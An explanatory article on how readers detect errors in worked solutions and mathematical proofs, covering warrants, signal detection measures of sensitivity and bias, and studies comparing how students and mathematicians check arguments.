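# How well novices find errors in worked solutions and step-by-step arguments

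## What it takes to find an error in a worked solution

In mathematics and science education, error detection means reading a written solution and deciding whether it is correct. Teachers do it when they mark homework, and students do it when they check their own or their classmates' work. Some textbook authors deliberately print wrong solutions for learners to correct. Since about 2023, many more people have had reason to check solutions, because anyone with a chatbot can get a complete step-by-step answer to a problem they could not have solved alone.

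A problem about shopping shows where the difficulty lies. A shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?

Step 1: 20% of 80 is 16.
Step 2: 80 + 16 = 96, so the original price was $96.

Both calculations are correct, but the answer is wrong because the shop took 20% off the original price. The $80 sale price is therefore 80% of the original, which was $100. A reader who only checks the arithmetic line by line will miss the error, however careful they are.

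### Solutions, warrants and readers

A worked solution is a problem together with the written steps that lead to its answer. Teachers mostly use correct ones. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the standard worked example, whose derivation is correct, from the erroneous example, which contains wrong steps for students to find and correct. A proof is also a worked solution, with a theorem in place of the problem. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) uses "proof" only for correct arguments, because the word implies success, and calls a text an "argument" while its correctness is undecided.

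The error in the shirt solution is a false warrant. A warrant is the reason why a step follows from earlier steps or known facts. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, take the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and point out that warrants often stay unwritten, especially where the author thinks readers can easily supply them. Step 1 has an unwritten warrant, roughly "the discount was 20% of the sale price". Most people can see that this is false once it is written down, but a reader of the original two lines has to notice that the step needs a reason, work out which reason the writer had in mind, and judge it. Step 2 has a sound warrant (the original price is the sale price plus the discount) but uses the wrong number from Step 1.

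The same pattern appears among the common fraction errors that Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues list. A student who writes 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8 has correctly added the numerators and the denominators, but has applied a rule for whole numbers that does not work for fractions.

Validation is reading an argument to decide whether it is correct. In *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, Selden and Selden (2000) use the word for what mathematicians do with a proof beyond ordinary reading. Mathematicians ask and answer their own questions, recall definitions and theorems, and sometimes construct whole missing sub-arguments. A validation written out in full is often much longer than the argument itself. Selden and Selden think that checking the solution to an ordinary problem takes similar reasoning, and their 2003 article adds that many of the mathematicians in their ongoing inquiry agreed. If they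 are right, research on proofs is also relevant to solutions of everyday problems, though the similarity is an expert judgment that they did not establish by experiment.

A novice is a reader who lacks the training to solve such problems reliably. The label depends as much on the problem as on the person, so an engineering student may be an expert on discounts and a novice in number theory. This matters when interpreting studies, because researchers often recruit whoever is available. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked undergraduates at two American universities to check solutions to grade-school word problems. All of them had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, so most could presumably have solved the problems themselves. The results are better evidence of how fairly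 capable readers check easy material than of how novices do.

### Four separate achievements

Finding an error in a worked solution involves at least four tasks: suspecting that something is wrong, calling the solution wrong, locating the error, and correcting it. A reader can succeed at some of these and fail at others.

In the shirt example, a reader might feel uneasy about $96, an odd price for a shirt, but check no further. Another might test the answer by taking 20% off $96. That is $19.20, which leaves $76.80 rather than $80, so this reader knows the answer is wrong but not which step caused the error. Localisation means naming the step at which the solution first goes wrong, here step 1. Correction also requires knowing to divide 80 by 0.8. A reader who already knows this may calculate $100, see that it differs from $96, and reject the solution without examining any of its steps.

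A right verdict can also rest on a bad reason. Some undergraduates interviewed by Selden and Selden gave importance to errors in parts of an argument that didn't affect whether it proved the theorem. If the researchers had recorded only "correct" or "incorrect", they could not have distinguished these students from those who found the real fault. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues required anyone who rejected a solution to name the faulty step. Among participants who read plain step-by-step text, 73.5% of verdicts were right, while accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 66.1%.

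Some errors cannot be localised to a single line. Selden and Selden distinguish errors confined to a small part of a proof from more global ones. Suppose someone solves the shirt problem by writing 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, then 100 − 80 = 20, and gives $20 as the answer. Each step follows from the one before it, but the solution finds the size of the discount, which is not what the problem asked for. A reader can find this error only by comparing the answer with the problem.

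Classroom exercises often supply some of the four achievements. When a teacher asks students to find and correct the mistake in a worked example, the students already know there is one. According to Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, a student must still keep the correct steps in mind while identifying the wrong one, explaining why it is wrong and replacing it, all of which takes up working memory. But success at this exercise does not show whether the same student would have noticed the error without a warning.

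### Measuring detection

Someone who calls every solution wrong will never miss an error. Measuring how well a reader finds errors therefore requires knowing both how many errors they catch and how often they call correct solutions wrong.

Researchers need two proportions to measure how well a reader finds errors. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed solutions that the reader calls flawed. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct solutions that the reader calls flawed. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception tasks, such as deciding whether a tone had sounded. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how the theory extends to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and industrial inspection. It applies equally well to checking solutions.

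On this account, each solution leaves the reader with some doubt. Flawed solutions raise more doubt on average, but a sound solution in clumsy notation may raise more than a fluent wrong one. The reader calls a solution flawed when the doubt passes a threshold, called the criterion. A reader who lowers the criterion catches more errors, which raises H, but also rejects more good solutions, which raises F. A reader can raise H and lower F together only by getting better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones.

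Two formulas separate the ability from the threshold:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives the point that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0; nine tenths lies to the left of a point about 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.9) is about 1.28, and by symmetry z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity is then the distance, in standard deviations, between the average doubt that flawed solutions raise and the average doubt that correct ones raise. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell them apart at all. A negative c means a leaning towards "flawed" and a positive c a leaning towards "correct". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses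 the reading.)

A hypothetical reader, Ana, rejects 90% of flawed solutions but also 60% of correct ones. Another, Ben, rejects only 60% of the flawed solutions and 10% of the correct ones.

- Ana: d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and c = −0.77
- Ben: d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and c = 0.51

Ana catches more errors than Ben but is worse at telling flawed solutions from correct ones. Much of her high hit rate comes from her readiness to say "wrong". A formula in Stanislaw and Todorov converts d′ into the chance that a reader shown one flawed and one correct solution side by side would pick out the flawed one, which is about 77% for Ana and 86% for Ben. Ana may still be the better checker when a missed error could be very harmful, as with a drug dose, but that advantage comes from her lower threshold for saying "wrong", and Ben could lower his too.

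Confusing the two quantities has caused practical trouble before. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 radiologists were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because they had different thresholds for reporting a problem. Radiologists were later told to go through all images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

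The calculation assumes that doubt follows a bell curve for both kinds of solution and that the two curves have the same spread. A study can test these assumptions only if readers give graded ratings rather than just "correct" or "incorrect". Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly questionable. If doubt about flawed solutions varied about one and a half times as widely as doubt about correct ones, Ana's and Ben's rates would fit the same underlying ability, and the two readers would differ only in threshold. Comparisons of d′ between readers with very different biases therefore deserve some caution.

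### Why the percentage correct misleads

Many studies report a simpler figure, the percentage of solutions that readers classified correctly. This figure depends on how many of the test solutions the researchers chose to make flawed. The table gives it for Ana, Ben and someone who rejects every solution without reading it.

| Share of solutions that are flawed | Ana | Ben | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
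| 90% | 85% | 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 87% | 10% |

Ana and Ben stay the same from row to row, but which of them scores higher changes. The person who reads nothing outscores both of them in the top row, and someone who accepts everything would outscore them in the bottom row, with 90%.

The top row is the mix that Zhou and colleagues used, in which each participant saw nine flawed solutions and one correct one. A participant who marked all ten as incorrect would have scored 90% on verdicts, higher than the average in any of the study's four groups (the best was 85.6%). Participants also had to name the faulty step, which guards against this kind of guessing and makes the localisation figures more informative than the verdicts. But the design barely measures bias. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so their false alarm rate can only be 0 or 1, and z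 is infinite at both values. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of correct solutions the reader saw. When n = 1, both equal 0.5, so z can be calculated but is the same whether the participant accepted or rejected the correct solution.

A score at chance level can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding some ability to tell good arguments from bad. Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four arguments for one theorem, three of them flawed, and Inglis and Alcock summarise the students' performance before they received help as no better than chance. With that mix, a reader with H = 0.4 and F = 0.2 would be right exactly half the time but have a d′ of about 0.59, which indicates a modest ability to discriminate alongside a strong leaning towards acceptance. The overall percentage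 does not distinguish students who see no difference between good and bad arguments from those who see some difference but give the author the benefit of the doubt, and a teacher would want to respond differently to each group.

### Checking when nobody has asked

All of these measures involve prompted checking, in which a person is asked to judge a solution. In unprompted checking, a person notices an error while using the solution for something else, such as learning a method or finding the shirt's original price.

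Inglis and Alcock contrast validating a proof with reading it for comprehension. Someone reading for comprehension assumes, at least at first, that the proof is valid because of who wrote it or where it appeared. Mathematicians seem to counteract this assumption by habit. According to Selden and Selden, they may believe a theorem because a well-known colleague has asserted it and still read the proof as if the theorem were in question. Someone who turns to a worked solution for help with a problem has no obvious reason to read it that way.

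Readers who are asked to check a solution also learn that it may contain an error, and this alone may make them more willing to call something wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses of juries in which the wording of instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. If a request to check has a similar effect, it would raise both hits and false alarms. The hit rate of prompted readers is then more likely to be an upper limit on the rate for unprompted readers than an estimate of it. Unprompted detection is also harder to observe, because a reader who says nothing may have missed the error, or may have felt a doubt and carried on.

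People who read solutions written by AI systems are mostly in the unprompted situation, and many are novices who asked because they could not solve the problem themselves. The errors may also be hard to see. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), a case study of an AI model built for a large first-semester calculus course, describes the model's errors as often subtle. In that course the instructor reviewed the answers, and many students said they valued the human check. A person who puts the same question to a general chatbot at home has to rely on their own reading. Better models make flawed solutions rarer, which moves that person towards the bottom row of the table, where one solution in ten is wrong and a reader who accepts every solution is usually right but catches no errors.

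## How experts and novices read a proof they are asked to check

Much of the research on how people check proofs uses one small theorem about whole numbers: if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. For example, 3 divides 36, which is 6², and it also divides 6. The undergraduates in Selden and Selden's study read four attempts to prove the theorem. Later researchers gave the same four to mathematicians, which allows a fairly direct comparison of how novices and experts read.

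### Checking one step

One of the four arguments, slightly simplified, goes like this:

Line 1: Let n² = 3x, where x is a whole number.
Line 2: Then n × n = 3x.
Line 3: So 3 divides n.

Inglis and Alcock divide checking a step into the same three operations that the shirt problem required: noticing that the step needs a warrant, inferring the author's warrant, and judging that warrant.

Line 2 needs almost no warrant because it only rewrites n², but line 3 makes a claim about n when everything before it concerned n², so its warrant has to be substantial. "Then" and "So" look equally routine, and a reader moving at a steady pace can pass over both without noticing this difference.

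Suppose the reader does stop at line 3. The author's warrant may have been that any number that divides n² also divides n, which is false, since 4 divides 36 but not 6. Or it may have been the theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Line 3 follows from that theorem because 3 is prime and n² is n times n. Testing values of n will not show which warrant the author meant, because line 3 is true in every case.

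### When every line is right and the proof is wrong

A reader can carry out all three operations perfectly and still accept a bad argument. Here is another attempt at the theorem:

Line 1: Let n be a multiple of 3, so n = 3m for some whole number m.
Line 2: Then n² = 9m² = 3 × 3m².
Line 3: So n² is a multiple of 3.

Each line is correct and follows from the one before, but the argument starts from "3 divides n" and ends at "3 divides n²", so it proves the converse of the theorem. The same steps work with 4 in place of 3 (n = 4m, so n² = 16m² = 4 × 4m²), yet "if 4 divides n², then 4 divides n" is false, because 4 divides 6² = 36 but not 6. An argument of this form therefore cannot prove the theorem, even though the theorem is true for 3.

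As with the shirt solution that gives the discount instead of the original price, no single line of this argument contains the fault. Selden and Selden use the term "proof framework" for the opening and closing that a theorem requires of its proof. Here the author should suppose that n² is a multiple of 3 and conclude that n is a multiple of 3. Selden and Selden also reprint a textbook exercise, on the claim that if m² is odd, then m is odd, in which the same fault is harder to see. The "proof" assumes that m is odd, correctly shows that m² is odd, and then repeats the claim word for word as its last line, so a reader who only glances at the ending will find what they expected.

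### Eight undergraduates and four arguments

Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates in the early weeks of an introductory proof course at an American state university. Four were mathematics majors and four were preparing to teach secondary school mathematics. Each spent about an hour with the interviewer, who was also their instructor. They first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. Next they read the four arguments one at a time, thinking aloud, and said whether each was a proof. They then looked at all four together and gave final verdicts, for which the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure".

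Students from an earlier year had written the arguments for a take-home test:

- Argument A contains many errors. The author treats odd and even numbers separately for no good reason, writes odd numbers as 3n + 1, and uses n for two different numbers in the same equation.
- Argument B is a correct proof. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n = 3k + 1 or n = 3k + 2. Squaring either one gives a number that is one more than a multiple of 3, so n² is not a multiple of 3 either.
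- Argument C is the three-line argument about n × n = 3x, with nothing to support its last step.
- Argument D opens correctly by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3. But the next line says that n = 3m, which is what the author had to prove, and the rest is essentially the converse.

The students gave 32 first verdicts in total. Fifteen were right, or 46% (the paper rounds down), eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". By the end, 26 of the 32 were right, or 81%.

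Selden and Selden call the first verdicts no better than chance, which is a little harsh because it counts "unsure" as a failure. Students gave a definite answer in 23 of the first verdicts, and 15 of these were right. The other eight all accepted flawed arguments. Students rejected flawed arguments in ten of 24 first verdicts, a hit rate of 42%. None initially rejected the correct argument, though three were unsure about it. The false alarm rate was therefore zero, but this means very little because it comes from eight verdicts on a single argument.

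Wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six, so most of the net gain in correct verdicts came from students who had been unsure and finally had to choose. Random guessing on those nine unsure verdicts would have raised the number correct from 15 to about 20. The remaining gain of about six is better evidence that the students had learned something about the arguments. Much of the change came from Argument D, which two students judged correctly at first and seven at the end.

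### What the students noticed

Most of the errors the students found were local. In argument A, five of them commented on equations such as n² = 9n², and four pointed out that 3n + 1 does not represent an odd number. Most spent a long time on the line containing that expression. The line has four mistakes, but none affects whether the argument is a proof, because the author uses the line only to conclude that n² is divisible by 3, which was already assumed. The main problem in this part of the argument is that the author never reaches a conclusion about n.

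Selden and Selden describe this as attention to surface features, meaning notation and calculations rather than the logical relations between steps. Students rarely commented on the structure of an argument. Only two said that argument D proved the converse, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves. Having worked through the problem probably helped them, but it also misled one of them, who had made a false start on her own proof and later "recognised" that mistake in argument A, which did not contain it.

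The students also relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One rejected argument C, saying she didn't understand the reasoning, and accepted argument D because it was the easiest to understand. Selden and Selden reject both arguments. A feeling of understanding is a reasonable guide to a textbook, where someone else has already checked the proof, but a poor guide to an argument whose steps are easy to follow and don't prove the claim.

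When Selden and Selden asked the students how they read proofs, the students said they went through the argument step by step, read it more than once and tried examples. But few showed any sign of using examples during the interview.

One student, KC, changed her verdict on argument D during her interview. She read it aloud once and said she thought it was a proof. The interviewer asked why, and they discussed the algebra and wording for some time. KC then noticed that the author had shown something about m but not about n, and after half a minute of silence she said it wasn't a proof. When the interviewer asked where the m had come from, she went back to the second line and saw that the author had started in the wrong place. Over the whole interview, she went from one correct verdict to four.

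The interviewer never told students whether an argument was valid, but questions like "where did that m come from?" pointed to the faulty line, and the interviewer also explained some conventions of proof writing. The study had no comparison group who reread the arguments alone, so the 81% reflects how students did with the interviewer's help. Still, it shows that these students knew enough to judge the arguments better than they first had.

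### How mathematicians check the same arguments

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber asked eight research-active mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States to think aloud as they checked arguments A to D. He then gave them up to four harder arguments that an advanced undergraduate might meet. All the arguments came from number theory, and none of the eight did research in that field. Six of them still finished the four student arguments in under ten minutes, whereas one of Selden and Selden's students had spent 15 minutes on argument A alone before wrongly accepting it.

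Seven of the eight mathematicians worked in two stages. They first identified the type of proof, mainly from its assumptions, and checked individual lines only if the structure was acceptable. One saw that argument B started from the opposite of its conclusion and identified it as a proof by contradiction before checking any algebra. Another rejected argument D at its second line because the author was "assuming the conclusion". All eight rejected arguments A and D.

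Weber's results on individual steps are more surprising. Of the 225 assertions the mathematicians considered, they accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then persuaded themselves that the assertion followed. Of these 77, 71 were in the harder arguments.

| How the mathematicians resolved a doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| Proved the step themselves | 15 |
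| Gave an informal argument from properties of the numbers | 33 |
| Looked at examples | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

When mathematicians doubted a step, they settled the doubt with a proof only about one time in five. For example, one of the harder arguments claims that a number which leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 cannot be a perfect square. One mathematician proved this by noting that such a number is odd, so it could only be the square of an odd number, but (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Another checked the squares of 5, 6, 7 and 8, which leave remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0, then tried 24² and was satisfied.

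The 19 cases with examples vary a good deal in strength. In seven, the mathematician worked through one example and saw that the same reasoning would apply to any other number, which is nearly a proof. In four they generalised from a pattern, and in six they looked for a counterexample and found none. In the other two, they accepted a general claim after testing a single number.

These mathematicians often skipped the second of Inglis and Alcock's operations. They found their own reason to believe the step instead of reconstructing the author's warrant. Inglis and Alcock point out that this shortcut presumably works only when the reader thinks the step is true. A reader who wants to reject a step because its warrant is bad needs to know which warrant the author intended.

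Weber suggests two possible reasons why mathematicians who would never accept examples as proof of a new theorem accepted them when checking a proof. They may have seen how to turn the examples into a proof and not bothered to do it, or they may have been content to be fairly sure and read on. He cannot tell from his interviews which is right. He reports that they chose their examples carefully. One mathematician who was checking whether every whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number tried powers of 2, then odd numbers, then an even number that was not a power of 2. A novice who tried a few numbers without knowing which ones could cause trouble would get much less from the method.

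### Where readers look

Thinking aloud may change how people read by pushing them to explain steps they would otherwise have passed over, and people cannot report what they do unconsciously. Inglis and Alcock therefore recorded eye movements, using cameras built into a computer screen. Their readers were 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. The students had good school results and had completed two semesters of university mathematics, including courses with proofs. Each person worked alone, without a time limit, and judged whether each of six arguments was valid. The first four were arguments A to D.

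The table shows how many readers in the three studies called each of those four arguments a valid proof.

| Argument | Selden and Selden: students, first verdict (of 8) | Same students, final verdict (of 8) | Inglis and Alcock: students (of 18) | Inglis and Alcock: mathematicians (of 12) | Weber: mathematicians (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (many errors) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
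| C (gap) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| D (converse) | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The Loughborough students accepted the converse argument exactly as often as the correct one. Six of the 12 mathematicians accepted a fifth argument, about calculus, and six rejected it. The last argument, about prime numbers, contained a false statement. All 12 mathematicians rejected it, but eight of the 18 students accepted it. Overall, the students rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes (A, D and the one about primes) 48% of the time, only slightly more often than they rejected correct arguments (39%, if argument B counts as correct). The mathematicians rejected those three arguments every time.

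However, experts are not a perfect standard. Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected argument B, some for its style, and the group also disagreed about the gap in argument C. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports the same kind of disagreement among 109 mathematicians over a calculus argument.

The eye movements fit Selden and Selden's account of surface features, but they suggest that the students were neglecting the words rather than being distracted by the formulae. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%, yet the two groups looked at formulae for about equally long (370 and 349 seconds respectively over the six arguments). The percentages differed because the mathematicians spent more time on the words between the formulae, which carry most of the logic ("suppose",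 "since", "thus").

Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often than students did, 78.8 times per argument compared with 53.3. Nearly all the extra movements were between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, and tested this on the argument about primes. They classified each transition from one line to the next by whether it needed a warrant, and counted how often readers looked back from a line to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a warrant than at those that did not, compared with 5.0 more times for students.

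The test is suggestive but imperfect, because six transitions needed a warrant and only two did not. If the counts are simple totals, anyone who looks back often will show a larger difference between the two kinds. Still, both groups looked back significantly more where a warrant was needed. The students may therefore have noticed many of the places that needed a warrant but put less effort into finding one. Eye movements cannot show whether either group found the right warrant, or how well they judged it.

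### Do mathematicians skim first?

Inglis and Alcock also used the recordings to examine a claim about how experts begin. Weber and Mejía-Ramos's *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011) distinguishes two ways of reading. Readers zoom in when they go line by line and fill the gaps between successive statements, and zoom out when they treat the proof as a few large blocks and ask whether these fit together to give the theorem.

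Several of Weber's mathematicians said that they look over the whole proof first. One said that he reads through it "to get the big picture" and then returns for the details. Readers who do this should look at the last line early. But Inglis and Alcock found that, on average, mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and students 66% of the way through. The figures were almost the same for argument B alone, which has two cases and so more structure to survey. One mathematician said after the session that she typically scans a proof before reading it closely, but the recording of her eye movements did not show this.

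Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected that averages can hide a lot of skimming. They reanalysed the data in 2013 and concluded that half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through of the calculus argument within 30% of their reading time, counting the first glance at the last line as the end of the read-through. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, replied that a single glance is weak evidence, because a blink or a head movement can produce it. One reader's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return there until 51%, and in between the reader went through the argument more or less in order. The reply is convincing on this point. Weber and Mejía-Ramos also objected that the arguments were too short for skimming to be useful, and Inglis and Alcock accepted that these were much shorter than research proofs.

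In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments about how they believe they read proofs. Of these, 92% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

To deal with the problem of length, Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, asked ten mathematicians each to choose a research paper they already planned to read. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the readings took 17 to 65 minutes. The researchers counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention, smoothed to remove stray glances, reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. By this measure, none of the ten skimmed. The researchers also saw no skimming when they looked line by line at how each person read the first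 self-contained argument in the paper.

This makes it unlikely that nearly all mathematicians routinely skim, as Inglis and Alcock defined it. It doesn't settle how they check a long proof, because the ten were reading to write a summary, not to decide whether the paper was correct. They also had to move through the pages in sequence, which may have discouraged them from jumping ahead. Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians may consider an hour with a research paper a skim.

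Checking the structure of an argument does not seem to require skimming it, at least when the argument is short. Weber's mathematicians said that they skimmed, but according to Inglis and Alcock none of them did so while thinking aloud. They recognised the method of proof from the opening lines and kept the theorem in mind as they read on. That was enough to reject argument D at its second line, although half of Selden and Selden's students at first judged the argument valid. Selden and Selden suspect that students could learn this check fairly easily, because comparing an argument's assumptions and conclusion with the theorem takes little understanding of the mathematics in between.

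## How prior knowledge affects which errors are found

A reader can spot a proof of the converse by comparing the beginning and end of the argument with the theorem, but checking the steps in between takes some knowledge of the subject. A reader who misses a faulty step may lack the relevant fact, may share the author's misconception, or may know enough to see the error but not use that knowledge. All three readers judge the argument correct, but they need different kinds of help.

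### Why a reader misses an error

Step 1 of the shirt solution takes 20% of the $80 sale price. One reader accepts this because they have never learned that a shop's discount is a percentage of the original price. Another accepts it because they believe, as the solution's author presumably did, that adding 20% undoes a 20% cut. A third knows that the discount applies to the original price, and would have used this when solving the problem, but accepts the step after checking only that 20% of 80 is 16.

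Suppose a teacher points to step 1 and asks, "Why 20% of 80?" The reader with unused knowledge would likely see the error without further help. The reader who lacks the fact can't check the step, so they would likely be unsure or guess until someone tells them what a discount is. The reader with the misconception would likely defend the step, probably with the same reason the author had. The teacher needs to show this reader a case where the belief gives the wrong answer. For example, 20% off $100 leaves $80, but adding 20% to $80 gives only $96.

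A misconception can also push a reader's sensitivity, d′, below 0. Readers who merely lack the relevant fact cannot tell a flawed solution from a correct one, so their d′ should be close to 0. But readers who would have answered $96 themselves will find the flawed solution convincing and reject one that gives $100. If they reject 20% of flawed solutions and 60% of correct ones, their d′ is −0.84 − 0.25 = −1.09. A class that includes both readers who know the fact and readers with the misconception could therefore have an average d′ near 0, even if hardly anyone is guessing.

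Pointing to a step is an imperfect test, since a reader who understands nothing may call the step wrong only because the teacher singled it out. A researcher can guard against this by asking the same neutral question about correct steps and requiring a reason for each answer.

### Knowing a case that breaks the rule

The knowledge a reader lacks is often an example. A reader who does not think of a number like 6 may believe that 4 divides n whenever it divides n² (4 divides 36 but not 6). Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025), in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, propose that knowledge of examples is central to how knowledge affects deductive reasoning. They define it as the ability to generate specific examples of general possibilities and to categorise them. On this account, two readers who are equally good at logic could judge the same step differently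 because only one of them thinks of a counterexample.

Students who mark each other's proofs do use examples in this way. *Évaluation entre pairs en mathématiques* (2023), a French-language study of such marking, reports that when a script relied on a false general claim, the markers produced counterexamples. Most of these claims came from applying a course theorem without checking all its conditions. In one script, for instance, the author seemed to assume that every convergent sequence converges to the least upper bound of its terms. That is true of a convergent sequence that never decreases, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0, and its least upper bound is 1. In another script, the author claimed that the first term of a sequence was its greatest lower bound. A pair of markers objected that if the sequence were decreasing, its later terms would fall below the first.

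The same students gave examples when they rejected a step, but when they accepted one, they mostly gave no reason beyond saying that it was right, although some compared it with the marking notes they had received. If students usually check this way, a student who cannot think of a counterexample will accept a false claim, and a listener will not be able to tell from what they say whether they had good grounds for accepting it.

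### Readers who share the author's mistake

First-year mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University provided an example of a shared misconception when they judged each other's answers to a calculus question. Jones and Alcock, in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), gave them a function of two variables, x and y, defined in three pieces:

- 0 if x is negative
- x² if neither x nor y is negative
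- −x if x is not negative but y is

The students had to describe the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of a function. The function is not continuous, because its value is 4 at the point (2, 0) but jumps to −2 as soon as y drops below zero.

One student complained afterwards that at least half of the scripts they had read called the function continuous everywhere, and worried that people who believed this would mark correct answers wrong. Jones and Alcock call this an astute observation. It is one student's impression, not a count, but it describes a reader with a negative d′. Pointing to the words "continuous everywhere" would not help a marker who had written them a few days earlier.

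Students who check their own work still hold the misconceptions that went into it, so they should be especially poor at finding its errors. The software that paired up the scripts showed students their own script next to someone else's 29 times, and each time the student chose their own as the better one. Pride could explain this just as well, but a wish for higher marks probably doesn't, because the grades depended only on the experts' judgements.

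### Knowledge that readers have but do not use

Undergraduates who have passed several mathematics courses still miss errors they seem well equipped to find. Weber describes a 2005 study in which he and Alcock gave 13 mathematics majors a flawed proof in real analysis, the rigorous study of calculus. Six rejected the proof, but only two of them for a legitimate reason.

The flaw was an invalid warrant. Here is a short argument with a fault of this kind, which claims to show that the square roots of the whole numbers grow without limit:

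Line 1: If a and b are positive and a is less than b, then √a is less than √b.
Line 2: So the sequence √1, √2, √3, … keeps increasing.
Line 3: So the sequence eventually passes every number.

All three lines are true, but line 3 relies on the unwritten warrant that any sequence which keeps increasing eventually passes every number. This is false, since 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … keeps increasing and never reaches 1. A reader who tests line 3 itself will only confirm it, because √n does pass every number. They have no reason to look for a counterexample in a different sequence until they ask why line 3 follows from line 2. *Scaffold Write Debug* (2026), a paper on teaching proof in introductory real analysis, concludes from Alcock and Weber's work that students must check that each step follows from the previous ones, as well as whether each line is true.

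Six of the 13 students (46%) correctly rejected the argument, but only two of them identified a legitimate fault. That gap matters more than the hit rate. The other four gave reasons that did not justify rejecting the argument, so 11 of the 13 students had not identified a legitimate fault. The students also judged only one argument, which was flawed, so there is no measure of how often they would wrongly reject a valid one. A student who tends to reject everything would have counted among the six.

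At least some of the 11 probably knew the relevant fact. For an argument like the one about square roots, a mathematics major has almost certainly met increasing sequences that level off. But the verdicts alone don't show whether students failed to use what they knew or held a misconception, because a student may have met such sequences and still half believe that whatever keeps growing must grow without limit.

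Selden and Selden's interviews show more directly that questions can prompt students to use knowledge they already have. The student KC changed her verdict on the converse argument without needing a new theorem about divisibility. These interviews don't isolate the effect of questions either, since the interviewer's explanations of proof conventions may have taught a few students something they didn't know.

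It is less clear at what point students fail to use their knowledge. Inglis and Alcock mention another 2005 paper, in which Weber and Alcock attribute students' difficulties to the complexity of noticing, inferring and judging warrants, but don't say which of the three steps students fail at. The Loughborough eye movements are some evidence that noticing isn't the main obstacle, so many students may give up before they recall the fact that would settle their doubt.

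### Marked and unmarked errors

A student who misses the error in an erroneous example may learn it. *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* (Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews, 2016) summarises a 2007 study by Große and Renkl in which students explained both correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. The incorrect solutions helped advanced students with far transfer, which means solving problems unlike the ones they had studied. Novices did significantly better when the researchers highlighted the errors, but highlighting did not benefit the advanced students.

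A made-up problem suggests why prior knowledge could matter. A bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. A wrong solution gives the chance that both are red as 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. A student who knows that the first draw changes the contents of the bag will object to the second 3/5 (it should be 2/4, which makes the answer 3/10) and may understand the rule better for having objected. A novice who has to explain the same fraction can say that three of the five balls are red, which sounds reasonable but means the novice has practised the mistake. If the teacher has highlighted the second 3/5, the novice at least knows to look for a different explanation.

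Große and Renkl's results fit this account, but they measure learning rather than error detection. Far transfer measures what students can do with new problems afterwards, and students can find an error without learning much from it, or miss it and still learn from the correct solutions. The novices may have missed the unmarked errors, or they may have found them and had too little working memory left to learn anything, which is the burden that Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues describe. Marking an error also gives students more information than the teacher's question about step 1 did. It tells them both that the solution is wrong and where, so a novice who benefits from it has not shown any ability to detect errors. Tsovaltzi et al. (2009) also planned to give students help with erroneous examples, because students are not used to learning from errors.

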